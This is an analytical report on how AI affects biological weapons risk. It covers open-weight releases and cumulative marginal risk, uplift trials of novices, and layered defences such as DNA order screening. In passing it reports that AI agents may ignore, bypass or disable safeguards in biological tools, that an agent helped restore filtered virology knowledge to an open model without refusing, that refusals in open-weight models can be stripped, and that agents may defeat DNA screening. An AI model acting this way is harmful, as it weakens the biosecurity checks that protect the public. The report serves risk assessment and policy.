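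Finding out would require a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, but few developers of open-weight models run such tests. Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 model families for RAND, and only one met all of the review's evaluation criteria. Developers designed most of the usual tests for hosted models, so they often miss what people can do by altering the weights.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss depended partly on comparing it with models that were already public. If every developer makes this comparison, each release can add little risk while the total keeps rising.

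Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempted attack using the best available open-weight model has a 0.20% chance of success. A developer will release a new model only if it raises that chance by less than 0.10 percentage points. Each new model raises it by 0.06 percentage points.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
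| 1st | 0.20% | 0.26% | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |
| 2nd | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.06 points | 0.12 points |
| 5th | 0.44% | 0.50% | 0.06 points | 0.30 points |
| 10th | 0.74% | 0.80% | 0.06 points | 0.60 points |

Every release satisfies the developer's rule, but by the tenth release, each attempt is four times as likely to succeed. With 100 attempts a year, the average number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.8 a year.

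The ten releases also reduce the value of safeguards on other models. In the earlier example, restricting a model that gave attackers a 1.0% chance of success prevented 0.4 successful attacks a year when their fallback gave them a 0.2% chance. When the fallback gives them a 0.8% chance, the same restriction prevents only 0.1 a year, even though it is no easier to evade.

The rule also treats equivalent outcomes differently. A developer that skipped the first nine releases and published only the tenth model would break the rule by adding 0.60 points at once, while publishing all ten in small steps would produce the same total increase without breaking it. In practice, the steps might be too small to measure, because a difference of one or two points on a biology test can be smaller than the margin of error.

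OpenAI's researchers warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level without any clear jump, so they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. NTIA's test could miss such a gradual increase too, because it measures what a future release adds to existing open weights.

One remedy is to compare every new model with the models available on a fixed date. The second release in the example would then fail, because it would bring the total increase to 0.12 points. Another remedy is to set a ceiling on the chance of success, regardless of what is already public. Either rule would stop the gradual rise if all developers followed it.

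If only some developers assess a model's risk without comparing it to models already available, they will sometimes hold back a model although a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. That deprives legitimate users of the model and hardly inconveniences an attacker. Comparing a model to those already available is the right way to predict the effect of a single release when other developers' decisions are fixed, but it's a bad rule for a whole industry because developers' decisions affect one another.

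### When a competitor releases first

Some companies have written rules for this situation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risk had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

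A clause like this is defensible because a company that keeps strict safeguards while an equally capable unrestricted model is available may turn away vaccine researchers without stopping many attackers.

But the judgement about overall risk compares the company's plans with a world where the competitor has already released its model, so small increases in risk can add up here too. If several companies had the same clause, the least careful one could lower everyone's standards. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows this decline when the competitor's model is hosted, but it requires very little when the competitor has published the weights, because people can often strip an open-weight model's refusals within minutes.

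The effect of such a clause would depend on what evidence the company required. A competitor's high score on a general index should not be enough, since gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 ranked in a different order on general ability than on biology. Someone would have to remove the refusals from the competitor's model, test it on biology, and show that it gave attackers about as much help as the company's own.

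### Biological AI models as another source

A text model's safeguards don't stop someone from downloading a biological AI model. Most of these models are open, and very few have safeguards. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that more than 100 researchers have endorsed testing biological models for safety before releasing their weights. Developers have run such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

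Open biological models are also getting better and easier to run. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes a protein-design model that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025. The model combines abilities that used to require several models and runs about ten times faster than the previous version.

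For a novice, the main obstacle has been working out how to use such a model. It may run only from a command line, need carefully prepared data and return results a layperson can't interpret. AI agents, which are text models that can write code and carry out multi-step tasks, can do some of this work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents and found that they could choose suitable biological tools and begin operating them. Designing something dangerous with a tool is much harder than selecting and starting it, and Lee and colleagues recommend further tests of agents' design abilities.

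Agents may also help people alter biological models. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a commercial coding agent to try to restore knowledge that the developers of an open genetic model had filtered out. She finished in a weekend, for about $760, and the agent never refused or asked what the work was for. The altered model became better at predicting the viral sequences it had been trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was small enough to be due to chance.

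The experiment does not show how much the agent helped, because it had no comparison group and Lukosiute could build on code that other scientists had published. It also provides little evidence about people who know neither biology nor AI. But it suggests that safeguards on a hosted text model can miss this route, because altering a biological model looks like ordinary software work.

Righetti and colleagues judged it safe to publish the result because other public models already outperformed the altered model at certain tasks relevant to misuse. The filter on the genetic model probably added little protection even before anyone undid it, because an attacker could have chosen a better model without a filter.

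Safeguards built into biological tools may not stop agents either. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents several leading AI companies, cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. The Forum also expects agents to get better at imitating restricted tools by using published papers and open-source software. If a hosted agent refused to help, an attacker could use an open-weight agent instead, provided it was good enough at the work.

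Building a new biological model is much cheaper than building a leading text model. Three graduate students took four months to build an open model that matched AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of biological molecules. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades to assemble and cost about $12 billion.

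If dangerous abilities require data of that quality, coding agents will not help an attacker much until someone publishes the data. Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong bottleneck, but that some narrow, harmful tasks might need very little of it. They add that agents could help assemble new datasets from information now scattered through papers' appendices.

NTI expects data shortages to widen the gap between open and proprietary biological models. This could make restrictions more useful than they are now. If companies trained the best models on private data and ran them only on their own servers, the open models available to an attacker would be considerably worse, and checks on who could use the hosted models would be harder to bypass.

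### The argument over open weights in 2026

Laws could in principle remove some of these substitutes by restricting open weights, but many technology companies oppose this. Their open letter of July 2026 had 25 signatories when it appeared, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly hosted models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. An early count put the number of companies at more than 70. By August 3 the letter had over 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full text.

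The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that hosted models are not safe by default either. Criminals can breach or misuse hosted models, outsiders cannot detect some of their failures, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that open weights let many more researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, increase competition, and let organisations keep control of their own data.

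The letter's main example of defence is cybersecurity, and it does not mention biology. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule can work for software flaws that a company can patch, but it is poorly suited to epidemics, because the demonstrated harm could be an outbreak and nobody could recall the model afterwards.

Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published a few days later, centred on the difference between the two fields. He worries that capable models could let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers.

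He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing to prevent biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, hosted or open, before release. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to them because it has the same interest in preventing biological attacks.

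Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, which compete with open-weight models, and many of the signatories sell chips, computing power or services to people who run open-weight models. These interests are a reason to look closely at both sides' arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

Neither side wants a general ban, so their positions are closer than the publicity suggested. They differ over who has to prove what before a developer publishes a model. Amodei wants developers to test for danger first, while the signatories warn against "premature restrictions". If tests were mandatory, governments would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and whether to compare a model with its latest rivals or with a fixed standard. A law that used the latest rivals as its baseline could allow all ten releases in the invented example.

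### An estimate in deaths per year

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological and similar weapons. He estimated that about 100,000 more people a year would die on average if developers released such models with open weights than if no such model had open weights and all hosted ones had good safeguards.

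Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt estimated that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and guessed that the open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.

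Greenblatt's figure is about eight times the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's main scenario, but Righetti counted only lone wolves and small groups. Both results depend heavily on how many people would attempt an attack. Greenblatt thinks this number could rise sharply if a widely publicized early incident inspired imitators, as has happened with mass shootings. Critics replied that terrorists rarely seem to choose the most destructive plan available. Greenblatt agreed that few people would try, but thought it hard to be confident that nobody even slightly competent would.

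He valued the loss of life at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. Even so, he thought releasing such models was probably better than withholding them, because he was more worried that AI systems would eventually take control from humans, which he gave a roughly 30% chance. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies study and retrain capable models, and they show the public what AI can do. He expected both effects to lower the chance of a takeover enough to outweigh the deaths.

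He did not campaign for such releases, which he said would mean "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He wanted companies that made them to at least filter virology out of the training data and evaluate their models properly. He also expected open release to become harmful overall once models were more capable, for example when they could substantially speed up AI research.

People who think an AI takeover is unlikely have little reason to accept this trade. Even someone who shares Greenblatt's concern could object that few safety researchers seem to use the largest open-weight models. One critic argued that these researchers mostly work with models of about 8 to 32 billion parameters, so developers could keep most of the research benefit by releasing the weights of only small models, at least until those became dangerous too. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but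 expected researchers to use larger models as the software for running them improved.

His estimate also assumes that no model above the threshold already has open weights. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above it when used to its full potential. Open-weight models have since surpassed o3 on general ability, so some may already be above the threshold. If one is, withholding the next similar model would prevent far fewer than 100,000 deaths a year, because attackers could use the one already available.

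## What AI adds to the internet, textbooks and human experts

An unrestricted model that anyone can download undermines the restrictions on similar models, but this matters only if such models help attackers more than a search engine, textbooks and a helpful biologist would. In studies so far, the measured benefit depends heavily on whether people are working at a computer or in a laboratory.

### How an uplift trial works

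In an uplift trial, researchers usually recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign them to attempt a task with or without an AI model. People who choose to use AI may differ from others in relevant ways, such as persistence, but random assignment spreads those differences across both groups. If enough people take part, a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

The measured benefit of an AI model depends on what the comparison group can use. Suppose 15% of people complete a task with the model. The model adds 13 percentage points if 2% succeed with no help, 5 points if 10% succeed with the internet, and 1 point if 14% succeed with a different AI model.

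Most trials compare people using AI with people using only the internet, which shows what would change if nobody had an AI model. This comparison is becoming artificial because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and researchers have to block those answers to keep the comparison group free of AI. An attacker refused by one model can still see them.

The choice of task matters too. Researchers can collect and mark written plans fairly quickly, but a plan that looks good may fail in practice. Laboratory work is a more realistic test, but it takes weeks, costs much more, and requires harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms.

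### The trials of 2024

Two early trials found no clear effect from giving people access to AI models. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had people play attackers and plan a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

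The participants used the public versions of the models, which had safeguards and sometimes refused to help. The trial therefore cannot show how much the same models would have helped without safeguards.

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, also published in 2024, included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and used a research version of the model with weaker safeguards. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the PhDs with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with access scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were not statistically significant either, so they may have been due to chance.

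Both results fit NTIA's conclusion that year that no model gave more help than the internet. But models then were much weaker than today's, and neither trial involved laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI and biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were novices at laboratory work but not typical members of the public.

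The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus to work on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials and taught safety, but did not explain how to do the tasks. All participants had four hours of training in using AI.

One group of 76 people could use only the internet. The other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

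The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference is almost no evidence of whether AI helped or hindered participants. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

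The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who leave.

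Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who completed a late step had usually completed the earlier ones, so the steps were not 22 separate tests and the evidence is weaker than it sounds. It still suggests that AI helped people start the tasks and get further, even if few of them finished.

### What the trial rules out

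Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

If 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet, the trial's results imply that between 15% and 52% would succeed with AI, with a central estimate of 28%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, having no effect on it or slightly lowering it. Under the statistical model, the probability that AI raises the success rate is about 86%.

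The result is evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold gain on a typical task, but only for novices like these, who had eight weeks and mid-2025 models.

For the three core tasks together, the estimated gain was a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If the true gain was 1.32, a perfect restriction on the models would have prevented about a quarter of the AI group's successes, assuming everyone it stopped could use only the internet instead. It would have prevented 57% of them if the gain was 2.35, and none if it was 0.69.

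The trial also bears on Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which assumes an AI system that raises science graduates' laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points, from 1% to 11%. In relative terms, that elevenfold increase is far outside the range Hong and colleagues found. In absolute terms, it is much closer, because multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.35 gives about 15.5%, a gain of 9 points. The 2025 models probably fell short of Righetti's scenario, but the trial does not show that they fell far short.

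Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Because the tasks proved difficult, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems from eight sets of tests, and some problems took up to 13 hours. With AI, their average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

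Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87). Those figures are ratios of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still well above the central estimate from the laboratory trial, and the range excludes the possibility that AI made no difference.

One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person must select all the correct ones and no others. Someone guessing at random on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, little better than guessing. Novices with AI scored higher than virology experts who had the internet but no AI.

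Reflection AI, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for models working alone. The company used a newer version of the test and left out the questions with images, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. The experts' average score was similar on both versions.

| Who answered | Test used by | Score |
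|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% |
| Experts without AI | Zhang and colleagues | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI | Zhang and colleagues | 27.7% |
| Experts | Reflection AI | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3, working alone | Reflection AI | 50.5% |
| Beam, working alone | Reflection AI | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.2, working alone | Reflection AI | 56.4% |

All three models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts on this kind of question.

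Models working alone also outscored the assisted novices on several tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI and 32.5% for experts. The novices must often have failed to ask for the right answer or to accept it when they got it.

AI did not help on one task, for which the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper it was based on. The group without AI scored 58%, slightly more than the group with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that because participants had the paper, they did not need to search for information, which is where AI might have helped most. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is only weak evidence that a model adds little for someone who already has the right document.

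The large average effect also has limits. Only ten people answered the written tests, though each answered many questions. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models, and an attacker might be less practiced and less patient.

### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The two studies used similar models from 2025, so model differences probably do not explain the gap. One likely reason is that experts wrote the test questions. An expert knows the technical terms, includes the relevant details and can spot a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not reliably do any of this.

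Novices may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. But using the models more does not seem to be enough on its own, since people who did so were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, which people gain by practising or watching someone else. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group's confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

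A lack of tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than people assume. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because it relies on practical skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

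Bad advice was another cause of failure. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. The choice required reading and computer analysis, so it should have suited an AI model.

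The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested the wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they had used those instead. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore up to 41% (12 out of 29), compared with the 21% (12 out of 56) implied by the original count.

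The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Of the 29, 17 still failed, so practical work remained a serious obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial might find a larger effect. This prediction is reasonable but still needs to be tested with people in a laboratory.

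A test question also has one answer, whereas laboratory work can require many correct decisions in a row. If a model gives good advice 90% of the time and each of ten steps depends on it, about 35% of people will get good advice at every step. People can notice failures and try again, but they must then work out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Existing tests may miss these problems because they use images and charts chosen for scientific papers. OpenAI has made a set of 100 routine tasks to measure how well AI agents interpret such results.

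### How forecasters responded

The laboratory trial's results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Completed all three core tasks | With the internet | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
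| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual results, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard their work is for beginners. But there were only 17 of them, so their median is not very precise.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that human activity would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The change was small partly because the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which would depend little on whether AI helps novices.

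Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a laboratory success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, only about twice the estimate for a trial that found no such gain. These forecasters therefore seem to think that most of today's risk comes from something other than novices' lack of skill, or that other obstacles would still stop most novices.

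The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on tests faster than most forecasters expected. The forecasters also made their predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

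### People with some training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The review also suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mainly work faster and get help with problems.

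Developers' own trials give some support to this. Anthropic asked PhD-level biologists to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and reported that those with Claude Opus 4.5 did almost twice as well as those with only the internet. In a later trial in 2026, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it. Even the best plans had flaws that would probably have made them fail.

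Anthropic has also tested novices. Zhang and colleagues report that its trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found a notable improvement in plans for acquiring biological weapons. That result contributed to the company's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the models and their safety tests. It wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons.

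This statement matters because a well-resourced group is much more likely than a novice to get through the laboratory work. But such a group also has better alternatives, including hired specialists and altered open-weight models. How much harm by such groups is prevented by restricting Mythos 5 depends on how far it surpasses those alternatives, which the statement does not establish. Anthropic also benefits from presenting its products as powerful, although admitting that a product is dangerous can bring regulation and bad publicity.

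All of the trained people in these trials wrote plans. One of the laboratory trial's organisers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), argues that researchers should start developing trials for experts now. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success in original research is harder to define, and dangerous subjects need closer supervision. Until researchers run such trials, there will be little direct evidence about the group that Righetti thinks accounts for most of today's risk.

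### The missing experiment

Nearly all of these trials compare people who have AI with people who do not, which is a sensible way to find out whether AI is dangerous. But a developer deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what the restriction would change, which means comparing the unrestricted model with the best alternative users would still have. That alternative may be another AI model.

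An ideal trial would have at least four groups. The success rates in this table are invented.

| What the group can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| The internet, with no AI | 5% |
| The internet and the newest hosted model, with safeguards | 9% |
| The internet and the best open-weight model, with its refusals removed | 12% |
| The internet and the newest hosted model, without safeguards | 15% |

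A trial with only the first and last groups would show that AI adds 10 percentage points to the success rate. But the hosted model's safeguards would lower the success rate by only 3 points for attackers who could run the altered open-weight model. Attackers who could not run it would fall back on the hosted model with its safeguards on, and the safeguards would lower their success rate by 6 points.

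Each existing trial covers part of this table. Hong and colleagues compared something close to the last group with the first. Zhang and colleagues compared models that had safeguards with the internet alone. About 90% of the participants who used AI gave no sign that the safeguards had hindered them. This suggests that people can get substantial help from a restricted model, at least on test questions that leave out the most hazardous material. If the same is true of real projects, the restricted model is a good fallback.

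The laboratory trial's AI group used the best hosted models of mid-2025, including GPT-5 in the later weeks. If the open-weight Kimi K2.6 is as close to GPT-5 in biology as it is in general ability, the group's results are now a rough guide to what novices could do with today's fallback. The fallback would then be only modestly better than the internet for laboratory work. A safeguard on a newer hosted model could still be valuable, but only if that model helped people much more in the laboratory than the fallback, which the trial could not test.

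Reflection AI came closer to the missing experiment in 2026, when it compared its open-weight model Beam with another, Kimi K3, before releasing Beam. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and assigned ten to each model. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert marked the plans against 14 elements that a successful plan would need.

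The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, and one person's score of 56 made up most of the Kimi group's total.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are some evidence for this, but the trial had no group with only internet access, so it cannot measure what either model adds. The one score of 56 also matters, because the danger of biological attacks comes from rare individuals, whose results an average or median can hide.

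The trial may also have measured the models' willingness to help more than their knowledge. Beam and Kimi K3 score about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests in another of the company's tests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Reflection AI does not say that it removed the refusals before the trial. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove them, so a trial of the altered models would have been more informative about the risk of releasing the weights.

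A full version of the missing experiment would have to be very large. By the standard formula, detecting a difference between 5% and 15% takes about 140 people in each group, and detecting one between 12% and 15% takes about 2,000. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total and, according to METR, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

Researchers could make the trial smaller by measuring progress on individual tasks, or by starting with written plans and repeating only the most important comparisons in a laboratory. METR's author says that most costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward. Adding a separate group for that model would still require recruiting more people.

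Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. METR's author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do that, so it would need the result before release.

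## Laboratory work, DNA screening and other barriers

Laboratory work is only one stage of an attack, so even a trial that found a large benefit in the laboratory would not show how many more attacks would succeed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step" on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. How much security a model safeguard adds therefore depends on how strong the other barriers are and whether the model can also help people overcome them.

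### How barriers combine

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack and have to get past two barriers. They need a sound plan, and then they have to do everything else, from obtaining materials to releasing the agent. With a model's full help, 20% arrive at a sound plan, compared with 5% using the best fallback. Of those with a sound plan, 5% manage the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

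With no restriction on the model, one attack a year succeeds. A safeguard that holds for half of the attackers lowers this to 0.625, so it prevents 0.375 successes a year. The safeguard's value rises and falls with the chance that an attacker completes the rest of the attack, as in the earlier example with a physical barrier. It would prevent 1.5 successes a year if that chance were 20%, and 0.075 if it were 1%.

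This simple relationship holds only if the barriers are independent, so that the model helps only with the plan. Suppose governments require DNA makers to check their orders, and this cuts the chance of completing the remaining steps from 5% to 1% for anyone without the model's help. The model might also help people get past these checks. The table shows what the safeguard adds if it does.

| Chance of managing the rest with the model's full help | Successes a year with DNA checks only | Successes a year with DNA checks and the safeguard | Successes the safeguard prevents |
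|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is no help against the checks) | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 3% (the model undoes half of their effect) | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| 5% (the model undoes all of their effect) | 1.0 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Before the checks were introduced, the safeguard prevented 0.375 successes a year. If the model doesn't help people get past the checks, the safeguard prevents only a fifth as many once the checks are in place. But if the model can defeat the checks completely, the safeguard prevents more successes than before, because the checks stop only the people whom the safeguard has kept from using the model.

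In an October 2026 podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra treated this kind of help as a separate risk, distinguishing AI that helps people bypass biosecurity controls from AI that makes biological weapons easier to acquire and AI that designs weapons not found in nature. There are signs that this risk is real. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may have made many current methods of checking DNA orders inadequate unless someone improves them. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has long advocated these checks, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

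Restricting a hosted model protects the checks only if no open-weight agent or biological AI model can do the same work.

### Hands-on skill

People who doubt that AI has changed the risk much often point to history. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, notes that lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have all attempted biological attacks, with limited success. CNAS attributes this to the difficulty of building and using such weapons. States have had more of the skills needed, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous programme. But biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and CNAS thinks states are unlikely to use them on a large scale in the near future.

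This record is reassuring, but it contains few cases, and the groups that failed may have lacked money, materials, patience or secrecy as well as skill. That makes it hard to tell how much their lack of skill alone contributed to their failure. They also had no tool that could suggest why an experiment had gone wrong. A beginner who got stuck had to search the literature or ask an expert, who might have become suspicious.

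Zhang and colleagues describe expertise as "previously a natural barrier" to hazardous experiments and argue that AI is weakening this barrier because people can now get expertise from a general-purpose model. Their study of novices at a computer supports this claim for choosing a method and diagnosing a fault. It is much weaker evidence about manual skill, and the laboratory trial found no clear increase in success on the core tasks.

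Automation could also make laboratory skill less of a barrier. NTI reports that automated platforms and "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers remotely, are removing the need for years of hands-on training. It thinks fully automated research led by AI may be possible within a decade. However, cloud labs can check who their customers are and what they want made. If attackers came to rely on these labs, such checks could replace some of the protection that lack of skill gives now, but only if the labs carried them out. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on automated labs and contract research companies for this reason.

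Forecasters expect the other barriers to matter even if lack of skill is no longer a barrier. When Parry and colleagues asked their panel to suppose that 50% of novices completed the laboratory trial's core tasks instead of 5%, the median forecast probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. Before they learned the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

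### RAND's nine measures

In August 2026 RAND (2026) proposed a strategy that relies on many imperfect barriers, on the grounds that no single one can prevent an AI-enabled attack. It concentrates on the worst cases, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. The strategy has nine measures:

| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models; managed access to sensitive systems |
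| Restricting materials | 1 | Wider checks on products and customers |
| Detecting misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing of warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |
| Deterring attacks | 3 | Early warning; tracing an attack to its source; rapid response to outbreaks |

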